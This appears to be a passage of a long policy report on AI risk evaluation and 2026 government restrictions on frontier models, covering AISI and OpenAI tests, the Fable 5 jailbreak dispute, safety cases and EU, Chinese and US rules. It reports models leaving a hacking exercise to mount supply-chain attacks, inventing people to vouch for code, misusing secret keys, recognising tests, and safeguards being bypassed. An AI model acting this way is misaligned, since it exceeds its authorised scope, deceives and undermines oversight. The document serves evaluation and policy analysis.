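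In September 2026 AISI published a test based on real incidents. It gave models a hard hacking exercise, told them that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if someone had left the internet connection on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing real was at risk. The test measured whether the models would leave the exercise and carry out a *supply-chain attack*, which means planting harmful code in software that other people use. With the filters that normally block hacking switched off, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2% (Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)). In some runs GPT-6 Astra invented people who vouched for its code.

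OpenAI had earlier given a lower figure from AISI's work, 60 of 499 runs (12%), and it is unclear why the figures differ. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but real users often give vague ones.

OpenAI's own test of much the same tendency ranked its models in the opposite order from AISI's. Its staff took extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target nearby that was not part of the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. Astra, the newer model, therefore looked far safer in OpenAI's test but several times more dangerous in AISI's. Both results could be right, because a model can learn to leave one kind of target alone without learning to leave all of them alone. OpenAI warns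 that zero attacks in this test does not establish good behavior elsewhere.

Some evidence also comes from outside simulations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that on 28 July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on several models, and that in 10 runs an agent acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of those runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants and found no confirmed case.

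Models misbehave at much lower rates in ordinary work, but they do far more of it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and flagged 34 for serious misbehavior, such as using a secret key without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the newer model's rate, a million such tasks would contain about 630 serious cases.

### Safeguards and the limits of testing

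Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, then add filters, monitoring and limits on accounts. The British government said in a press release that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a method that works for many forbidden requests had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

OpenAI has made similar progress. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms attacked the model with its filters in place and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for success. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some, and the company says it has taken measures against them.

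If testers try 300 attacks on a new model and every one fails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound given by the rule of three. At that rate, a million similar attempts would produce about 10,000 successes.

Even millions of failed attacks in a row would not show that a model is safe, because attackers do not try at random. They keep whatever nearly works and improve it. Once one of them finds a working method, others can copy it, so criminals might successfully exploit a weakness many times even if testers would find it only once in a million tries. The time a skilled team needs to find a first general method is therefore more informative than the share of attacks that fail. It is only a rough guide, since criminals may be more patient than testers or have better tools.

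A second safeguard helps less if the same trick defeats both, just as a backup aircraft control channel helps less if it can fail from the same cause as the first. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's refusals in biology separately from its filters.

### From a successful test to real damage

The last part of the forecast has the least evidence. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that they did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). An attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards and find a way into the network.

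Real attacks are hard to learn from because the victims seldom know how much AI contributed. In late November 2026, for example, an attack reportedly carried out with AI shut down many of the British welfare department's online services for days. The government had not said who was responsible when TRT Haber reported on the attack in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. To count this attack toward a model's marginal risk, a regulator would have to know which model the attackers used and whether they would have failed without it.

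### Tests that models recognize

AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41.1% of samples, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. The rate rose to 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

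A model might misbehave 10% of the time when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%, which is too low but still alarming. If it detects 99% of them, testers will measure 0.1% and probably approve it, even though it would behave the same way in real use as in the first case.

The 29.2% figure could also overstate the danger. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in them, so it may have attacked only because it had detected that nobody could be hurt. A model that attacks only what it judges to be fake could still do real harm, however. In earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly declared parts of the real world to be simulated before attacking them.

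Researchers can partly check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the results. OpenAI excluded the replayed coding tasks in which either model had written that it might be in a test, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on the rest. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down. A better remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work, for example by using real tasks, as OpenAI did.

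### Tests that are too easy

A test stops being useful for comparison once every new model gets full marks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, even at the lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the published flaws that the test includes. The company has retired two older hacking tests and is considering retiring two biology tests for similar reasons. A regulator can still conclude from a perfect score that a model has passed a danger threshold, but can't tell how far past it the model is or whether the next model is much more capable.

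Refusals create a different uncertainty. On one biology test, OpenAI's danger threshold was 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right, so whether it crossed the threshold depended on how OpenAI counted them. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the sensible choice when someone might later find a way around the refusals.

### What an AI safety case would contain

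A developer could use a safety case, as railways and car makers do, to explain how all this evidence fits together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. In September 2026 OpenAI published a post titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case for training has to rely more on forecasts and secure computers, because nobody can test the finished model yet.

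*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could make. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause the harm, and in November 2024 AISI published a template for that argument about hacking. The argument no longer works for GPT-6 Astra. The developer of such a model has to argue that the developer's controls would prevent harm even if the model or a user attempted it, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it. OpenAI relies on both arguments. The table arranges some of OpenAI's published evidence as claims in a safety case, with an objection to each. The layout is illustrative, not OpenAI's.

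| Claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals cannot get dangerous hacking help | 91.5% of trick requests refused; four outside firms found no serious way around the safeguards | Attackers adapt and share what works |
| The model stays within its task | No attacks on OpenAI's planted target; 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks | AISI's simulation; the model often recognizes tests |
| Nobody can steal the model | Encrypted weights, isolated networks | A hostile government may be more capable than any tester |
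| OpenAI can stop misconduct in time | Monitoring that can pause a conversation | The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can come first |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". If OpenAI published the model's weights, that context would change, and most of the evidence in the table would no longer support the safety case.

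The main danger is that people write the argument to support a decision they have already made, as Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. An AI developer racing its competitors has an even stronger reason to do this. A reviewer should therefore look for results that count against release, such as AISI's 29.2%, and check that the developer has answered them.

### Numerical limits on risk

A standard of "no unacceptable risk" can't be applied until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. A *risk threshold* would set that limit directly, for example by forbidding a release that adds more than a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people. Developers mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain things.

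*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A developer would first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that figure to set its capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds, because risk estimates are still so unreliable. In the example of the 1,000 criminals, suppose the limit is $50 million of expected harm a year. A model that could help one in five of them would then need safeguards that fail against no more than 2.5%, half the rate assumed earlier, and testers can at least try to check whether the safeguards meet that requirement.

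The $50 million limit lies well inside the range of $4 million to $2.7 billion, so experts could honestly disagree about whether a model exceeds it. The limit is still worth publishing, because a developer that claims to meet it has to say how many attackers it expects and how often it expects its safeguards to fail, and critics can then dispute those numbers. Meeting the limit should not be the only ground for approval, since a developer could usually find assumptions that bring its estimate just under it.

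### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as Critical but released the model on 3 September 2026 with its most dangerous functions restricted. According to OpenAI, the ordinary version completes 2.4% of requests to show that a software flaw is exploitable, while a version for vetted defenders completes 92%. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version. These are conditions on buyers and uses, like those on thalidomide, but OpenAI set them itself.

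Later that month, OpenAI dropped plans for an October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for later models.

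The two decisions are consistent if the danger from GPT-6 Astra came mainly from misuse and the danger from GPT-6.1 Astra mainly from its own conduct. Checking customers' identities keeps criminals from using a powerful model, but it doesn't stop the model from overstepping while working for an honest customer. Filters and monitoring might limit the damage, but the main remedy is to change the model.

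GPT-6 Astra also overstepped in AISI's simulation, which is a problem for this explanation. OpenAI could reply that its filters would block such attacks in ordinary use, and that its own tests showed an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be right, but outsiders would need comparable figures for the successor to judge whether it was much worse. GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale in mid-November, about seven weeks after the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says it released the model with stricter safeguards than those on the version AISI tested.

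These decisions show that a developer will sometimes give up sales because of predicted harm. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons for caution because it had just been through the Hugging Face break-in. It also ran most of the tests, chose the thresholds and made the decision, so a less careful company in the same position could have released both models.

### Waiting for better evidence

Some researchers conclude from this uncertainty that governments should learn more before they restrict anything. A rule based on a bad forecast can keep a useful model from the public, and legislatures seldom repeal a rule quickly once an agency exists to enforce it. The novice trial supports this view, because a regulator relying only on written biology tests would have expected AI to help beginners far more than it measurably did.

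Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before acting can itself bias the result. Tobacco and oil companies used that demand to delay regulation for years. Evidence of AI risks is also scarce partly because developers control access to their models and decide what to publish. Casper and colleagues would therefore start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, report on them and let outsiders examine them. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), who argue for evidence-based policy in *Science*, also want governments to help produce evidence faster, so the two groups disagree less about the first step than a reader might expect from the papers' titles.

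They disagree more about whether a model should be on sale while a regulator studies it. Waiting for the results means either approving the model or refusing it for now, depending on whether the regulator allows sales during the study, and that choice decides who bears the burden of proof.

How long to hold a model back should depend on how soon testing could give a useful answer. Now that Zero Energy exists, running it 12 times costs about $2,000 in computing at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, and most attempts finish within a day. If a model were held for a few weeks of these tests, the harm to its developer would be small compared with the damage from a serious attack. The novice trial took about eight months from its first experiments to publication, and by then developers had replaced the models it tested. A regulator who required a new trial for every model would end up refusing nearly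 all of them. Until someone finds a faster way to measure what beginners can do with a model's help, decisions about biological risk will have to rely on written tests, older trials and the strength of the safeguards.

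## The American restrictions on AI models in 2026

In June 2026, American officials barred foreigners from using one of Anthropic's new models a day after Amazon warned them about a weakness in it, without waiting for better evidence. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order disclaiming any requirement for developers to get permission before releasing a model.

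### Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking for general release. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing testing agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, reports had appeared a day earlier of a planned executive order that would make review before release mandatory.

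Officials had considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), but the order Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Under the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government gets a model for up to 30 days, and only if the developer agrees. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give officials access to it, and then help them choose the "trusted partners" who will get it next. The government would therefore see the model well before the public does. A model that could help someone make a biological virus, but not hack, would fall outside the order.

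Trump's order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as the source of a licensing power, but another clause preserves every power agencies already have. A further clause gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that relied on the disclaimer would have no claim under the order if an agency imposed such a requirement under a different law.

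In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out other gaps. The order does not define a covered frontier model, and a voluntary review does not cover any model whose developer declines to take part.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters to block hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

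Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). White House officials asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's protections (*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*, 2026). Anthropic received an order from the government at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

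The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government did not publish its reasons, so most of what outsiders know about the letter comes from reporters who saw copies. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic get an individual license, "until further notice", before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person", even one living in the United States. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. The company said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day.

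### The evidence and the alleged risk

Descriptions of what Amazon found differ widely. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

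Officials gave a far more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The NSA's reported conclusion does not settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show how many kinds of forbidden request the workaround unlocked or what those requests gave an attacker.

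Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. More than 80 signed an open letter within two days, and The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* later counted over 100 signatories. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws, but not uniquely so. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports the same judgment about the bypass. The specialists' expertise gives their view some weight, but unless they had seen Amazon's full report, they could not know whether it contained anything worse than Anthropic described.

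Lutnick described the danger differently in his letter. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, says the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Bloomberg says that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be accurate if he named a danger without giving evidence that it was likely, which would also match Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details.

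This alleged risk fits an earlier dispute better than it fits Amazon's discovery. According to the White House, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organization was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the June order to this concern, but Semafor could not establish who had used the model or how.

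If Chinese access was a large part of the reason for the order, that would explain why it included Mythos 5. A method of getting past Fable 5's filters made little difference to Mythos 5's few users, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. But if officials were worried about Chinese access, they should have examined how Anthropic chose its partners, and repairing Fable 5's filters would not have addressed that concern.

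### Marginal risk as a measure

Anthropic's defense was about marginal risk. If Kimi K2.7 can find the flaws in Amazon's report, a foreign spy gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into finding them. If Anthropic's evidence is right, this is a strong argument against restricting Fable 5 over those flaws.

The argument is weaker when applied to the model as a whole. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic called better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and somebody found a gap in them within days of release. A regulator should therefore also ask how much this discovery raised the chance of a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had found one for Fable 5 but that someone probably would eventually.

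Suppose that attackers with a universal jailbreak would do $20 billion of damage before Anthropic stopped them, and that switching the model off for three weeks would cost its honest users $600 million. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of attackers finding a universal jailbreak during those weeks is above 3%. At 1%, it would prevent $200 million of expected harm, and at 5%, $1 billion. Amazon's report might reasonably have moved an official's estimate across that threshold, even if every flaw in the report was trivial.

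So marginal risk was the right measure, but officials needed to apply it to Fable 5 with its safeguards as they might be after a few more weeks of attacks. Neither side published such an estimate. The comparison with other models also goes out of date. AISI has measured how quickly models with published weights catch up, and at that rate whatever danger Fable 5 added in June would have shrunk considerably by the winter.

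### Acting quickly

The officials' best argument is that a pause was easy to reverse and a successful attack might not be. Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or could cut off, so it could switch them back on after an investigation. A foreign intelligence service that used the models to break into American networks would keep whatever it had stolen. It can then be sensible to stop first and study the evidence afterward, just as it was worth testing the earlier product for a year before sale.

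Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes another reason from Axios, where one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. That is a reasonable use of a delay, but the same reason would apply to any model with similar abilities, whether or not anyone had bypassed its safeguards, and officials could have raised it before 9 June.

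It is hard to establish how much warning Anthropic received, because the accounts come mostly from unnamed people on each side. The officials' version below comes from Fox Business, Transformer and two other articles. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* includes the account of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's reporting. Anthropic's version comes from its public statements and from people close to the company.

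| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the models | They tried to get Anthropic to pause and failed | The government explicitly approved Fable 5 |
| The first warning | Anthropic brushed it off | The call gave no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes |
| Reaching Dario Amodei, the chief executive | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
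| Fixing the problem | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company never refused |
| Alternatives to an order | They spent hours "begging" for cooperation first | The order rested on a misunderstanding |

Accounts differ on what the 90 minutes were for. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) describes them as the time to comply with the order, while Fox Business's source linked them to the earlier call. In either account, Anthropic had hours at most to answer a claim about a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. Allowing so little time might be defensible in an emergency, but it is harder to defend if the government would not tell Anthropic what the emergency was, because nobody was better placed to check the claim or fix the problem.

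### The legal power and the remedy

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. But it had imposed license requirements on individual companies by letter, as in 2022, when it barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a license.

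Unlike an exported chip, a model usually does not cross a border when foreign customers use it. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back, and the experts Reuters consulted said export rules do not control this kind of remote access. The rules probably fit Anthropic's foreign employees better, since sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. If the experts are right, the department had doubtful authority over most of the people its order affected.

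The restriction was also poorly suited to the danger. As written, it let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a British hospital's security team from it. In practice, everyone lost access. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to force the model off the market. That is plausible, since officials had earlier tried to stop the release, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

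A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block the reported method within a day or two, or to limit security work to customers it had identified. Either requirement would have left the model available for ordinary writing and programming. Officials would reply that they had asked for a fix and did not trust the company to provide it.

### Conditions for return

The letter set out how to apply for a license, but reports of it mention no standard that Anthropic had to meet to get one. The company flew technical staff to Washington and negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", and he allowed some users to regain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic called these users "a set of US organizations", while *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes them as selected government organizations. The department lifted both controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and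 Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that, it said, blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help writing an industry-wide standard. It presented these as its own commitments, and nobody has published an agreement showing which of them, if any, the department required.

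The new filter makes the order harder to explain. It was aimed at one reported method, so it did little to prevent a universal jailbreak, if that was what officials feared. If they feared only the reported method, they had shut down a model over abilities that, according to Anthropic, people could get from weaker ones. The explanation most favorable to the officials is that they used the 18 days to check whether the narrow bypass was a sign of a wider failure, and concluded that it wasn't. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That supports this explanation, but it also suggests that the old safeguards had been adequate. Anthropic is the only public source for what CAISI concluded.

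Anthropic also claimed that the standard behind the order would "essentially halt" new releases by every frontier developer. That would be true if the standard required safeguards that nobody could bypass, since AISI had found a bypass in every system it tested. But the government cannot have held to that standard, because it let Fable 5 return while Anthropic was still saying publicly that complete resistance was probably impossible. The claim was a fair warning about the reason Anthropic believed it had been given, but it does not show that every rule allowing officials to act on a bypass would stop all releases.

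### Reasons, record, consistency and appeal

An American agency that refuses a drug or an e-cigarette has to explain how the evidence led to its decision. In his letter, as reporters describe it, Lutnick cited a danger and a law but did not connect them to any finding about the models. There can be good reason to keep such findings from the public, because a description of the weakness might help attackers. That reason does not justify keeping them from the company that had to repair the weakness, and it became less compelling once the new filter was in place.

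The public record is also poor. Amazon's report, the NSA's review and CAISI's tests presumably exist in government files, but outsiders have seen officials' reasons mainly through anonymous remarks and a few social media posts. Some of those remarks were about Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that, if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to bypass, the solution might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A company's willingness to fix faults is relevant to the risk, since a regulator relies on it after release, but whether officials like dealing with the company is irrelevant.

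The government may have acted inconsistently in two ways. If it approved Fable 5 before 9 June, as Anthropic says, it reversed itself within days. New evidence such as Amazon's report can justify a reversal, but the department would normally have to acknowledge the change and explain it. The government also left GPT-5.5 on sale, although according to Anthropic's tests that model could do everything described in Amazon's report. Officials could answer that GPT-5.5's safeguards held back less dangerous abilities than Fable 5's did, but nobody can tell whether that was their reason because they did not publish one.

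The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had put on a national security blacklist earlier in 2026 for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Transformer says this history makes it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to punish a company the administration dislikes. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. Officials also slowed down OpenAI's new model later that month, which is some evidence for that claim.

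An appeal would have been difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the general statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that remote access was outside the department's authority, or that the order violated the Constitution, but a lawsuit might easily have lasted longer than the negotiations. The department lifted the order so soon that it is still unsettled whether the 2018 Act covers a model on the developer's own computers.

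### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In June OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It gave the model first to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. This limit was still in place on 1 July, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The following week, Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent experts to answer questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model* carries Reuters' summary of the Axios report, which Reuters could not immediately verify. OpenAI released the model in July.

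This was a better way to handle a risky product. Officials raised their concerns before the general launch, so no customers lost a model they relied on, and a small group used it while testing continued. But the government still published no standard or reasons. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that officials considered uncooperative, so it is hard to know how freely it agreed.

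### A framework that nobody can read

Trump's June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. An official said they finished in time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share models with other governments.

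Some secrecy makes sense because, if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. This reasoning does not apply to deadlines, the form of a decision, how to contest it, or a general description of what makes a model too dangerous. The FDA, for example, tells drug companies what it requires of a trial, though they cannot know in advance how their own trial will turn out.

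Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. That is a strange choice on safety grounds, because developers who publish weights cannot recall them and so have the greatest need to know the rules before release.

### Developments since October

The testing center has become less open and less independent. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) reports that it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the center more influence and money, but critics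 fear that politics will shape its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The White House has meanwhile turned to the companies' internal controls. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord in September and met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors are to monitor whether models are safe, but the White House statement did not mention any requirement for government approval before a release.

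More of the record from June may still become public. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

### Whether a voluntary scheme became a license

Transformer concluded in June that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Lawyers were more cautious. Mondaq had suggested that joining the review might be almost mandatory in practice, and its *License To Model* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system in the title.

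The claim was literally true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, at least for foreign users, because the letter required a license. Officials also treated the voluntary order as binding. They told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it, and sources told Fox Business that the government had warned the company its release would be the first test case. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the post in full.

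GPT-5.6 is a less certain case. No known order stopped OpenAI from launching it, and the framework did not exist yet. But the company waited for an answer before selling the model widely, much as it would have under a licensing requirement.

The government has shown only that it can stop or delay a model from a large American company that depends on its goodwill, using a legal power that might not survive a challenge. This evidence does not support a claim about all frontier models. A general license would make unapproved releases illegal for every developer above some threshold, including one that refused to cooperate. It is unclear how far the government has continued to stop or delay models since August, because the framework is secret.

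The 2026 restrictions most resemble two older forms of entry control, notification and American drug law between 1938 and 1962. But under that law, when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, it knew what the application had to contain, that the FDA had sixty days to object, and that it had a right to a hearing if the FDA formally refused. Anthropic had no such deadline, standard or right to a hearing, so it could not have known on 9 June what would make its release acceptable.

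## Rules that would let a government block an AI model

Anthropic had no standard to meet in June because no American statute sets out when officials may stop an AI model. The European Union and China already have such rules, and members of Congress have proposed several. They differ in which models they cover, how much harm justifies action, who must prove it, who decides, what they can order, and what happens if the decision is late.

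### Rules in force

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models for developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, but does not need permission to release it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request safeguards if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. Where necessary, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

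Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A signatory has to show that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before releasing it, but the signatory sets the criteria and judges whether the model meets them. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model but does not have to wait for an answer before release.

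Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file their model with the internet regulator before opening a generative AI service to the public, if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the filing works much like a license. Under the technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

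Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets an official refuse a model's release. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law leaves companies to design their own precautions, has them disclose the evidence, and lets the government check their claims. This evidence is meant to inform later policy. Singer and colleagues add that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

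| Rule | Models covered | Harm threshold | Burden of proof | Who decides | Remedy | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Systemic risk | Developer for compliance, Commission for a restriction | European Commission | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Model stays on sale |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, if the developer signs | Risk above the developer's own criteria | Developer | Developer | No release | No effect |
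| China | Public services that could influence opinion | Failure of content and security tests | Developer | Internet regulator | No launch | Service waits |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ calculations | None for release | State, to prove a violation | Courts, in a case brought by the state | Fines | No effect |

China's rules support the critics' fear that officials would use a license to control what models say. The standard lists discrimination and commercial misconduct as risks, but also speech that undermines the state or the socialist system. The rules also do not cover the dangers of testing. A company does not have to file a model it uses only internally, so a Chinese developer could run the kind of hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

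California's law could stop a release indirectly. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model with a certain capability, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the developer sets that limit itself and may change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

### New York's abandoned ban

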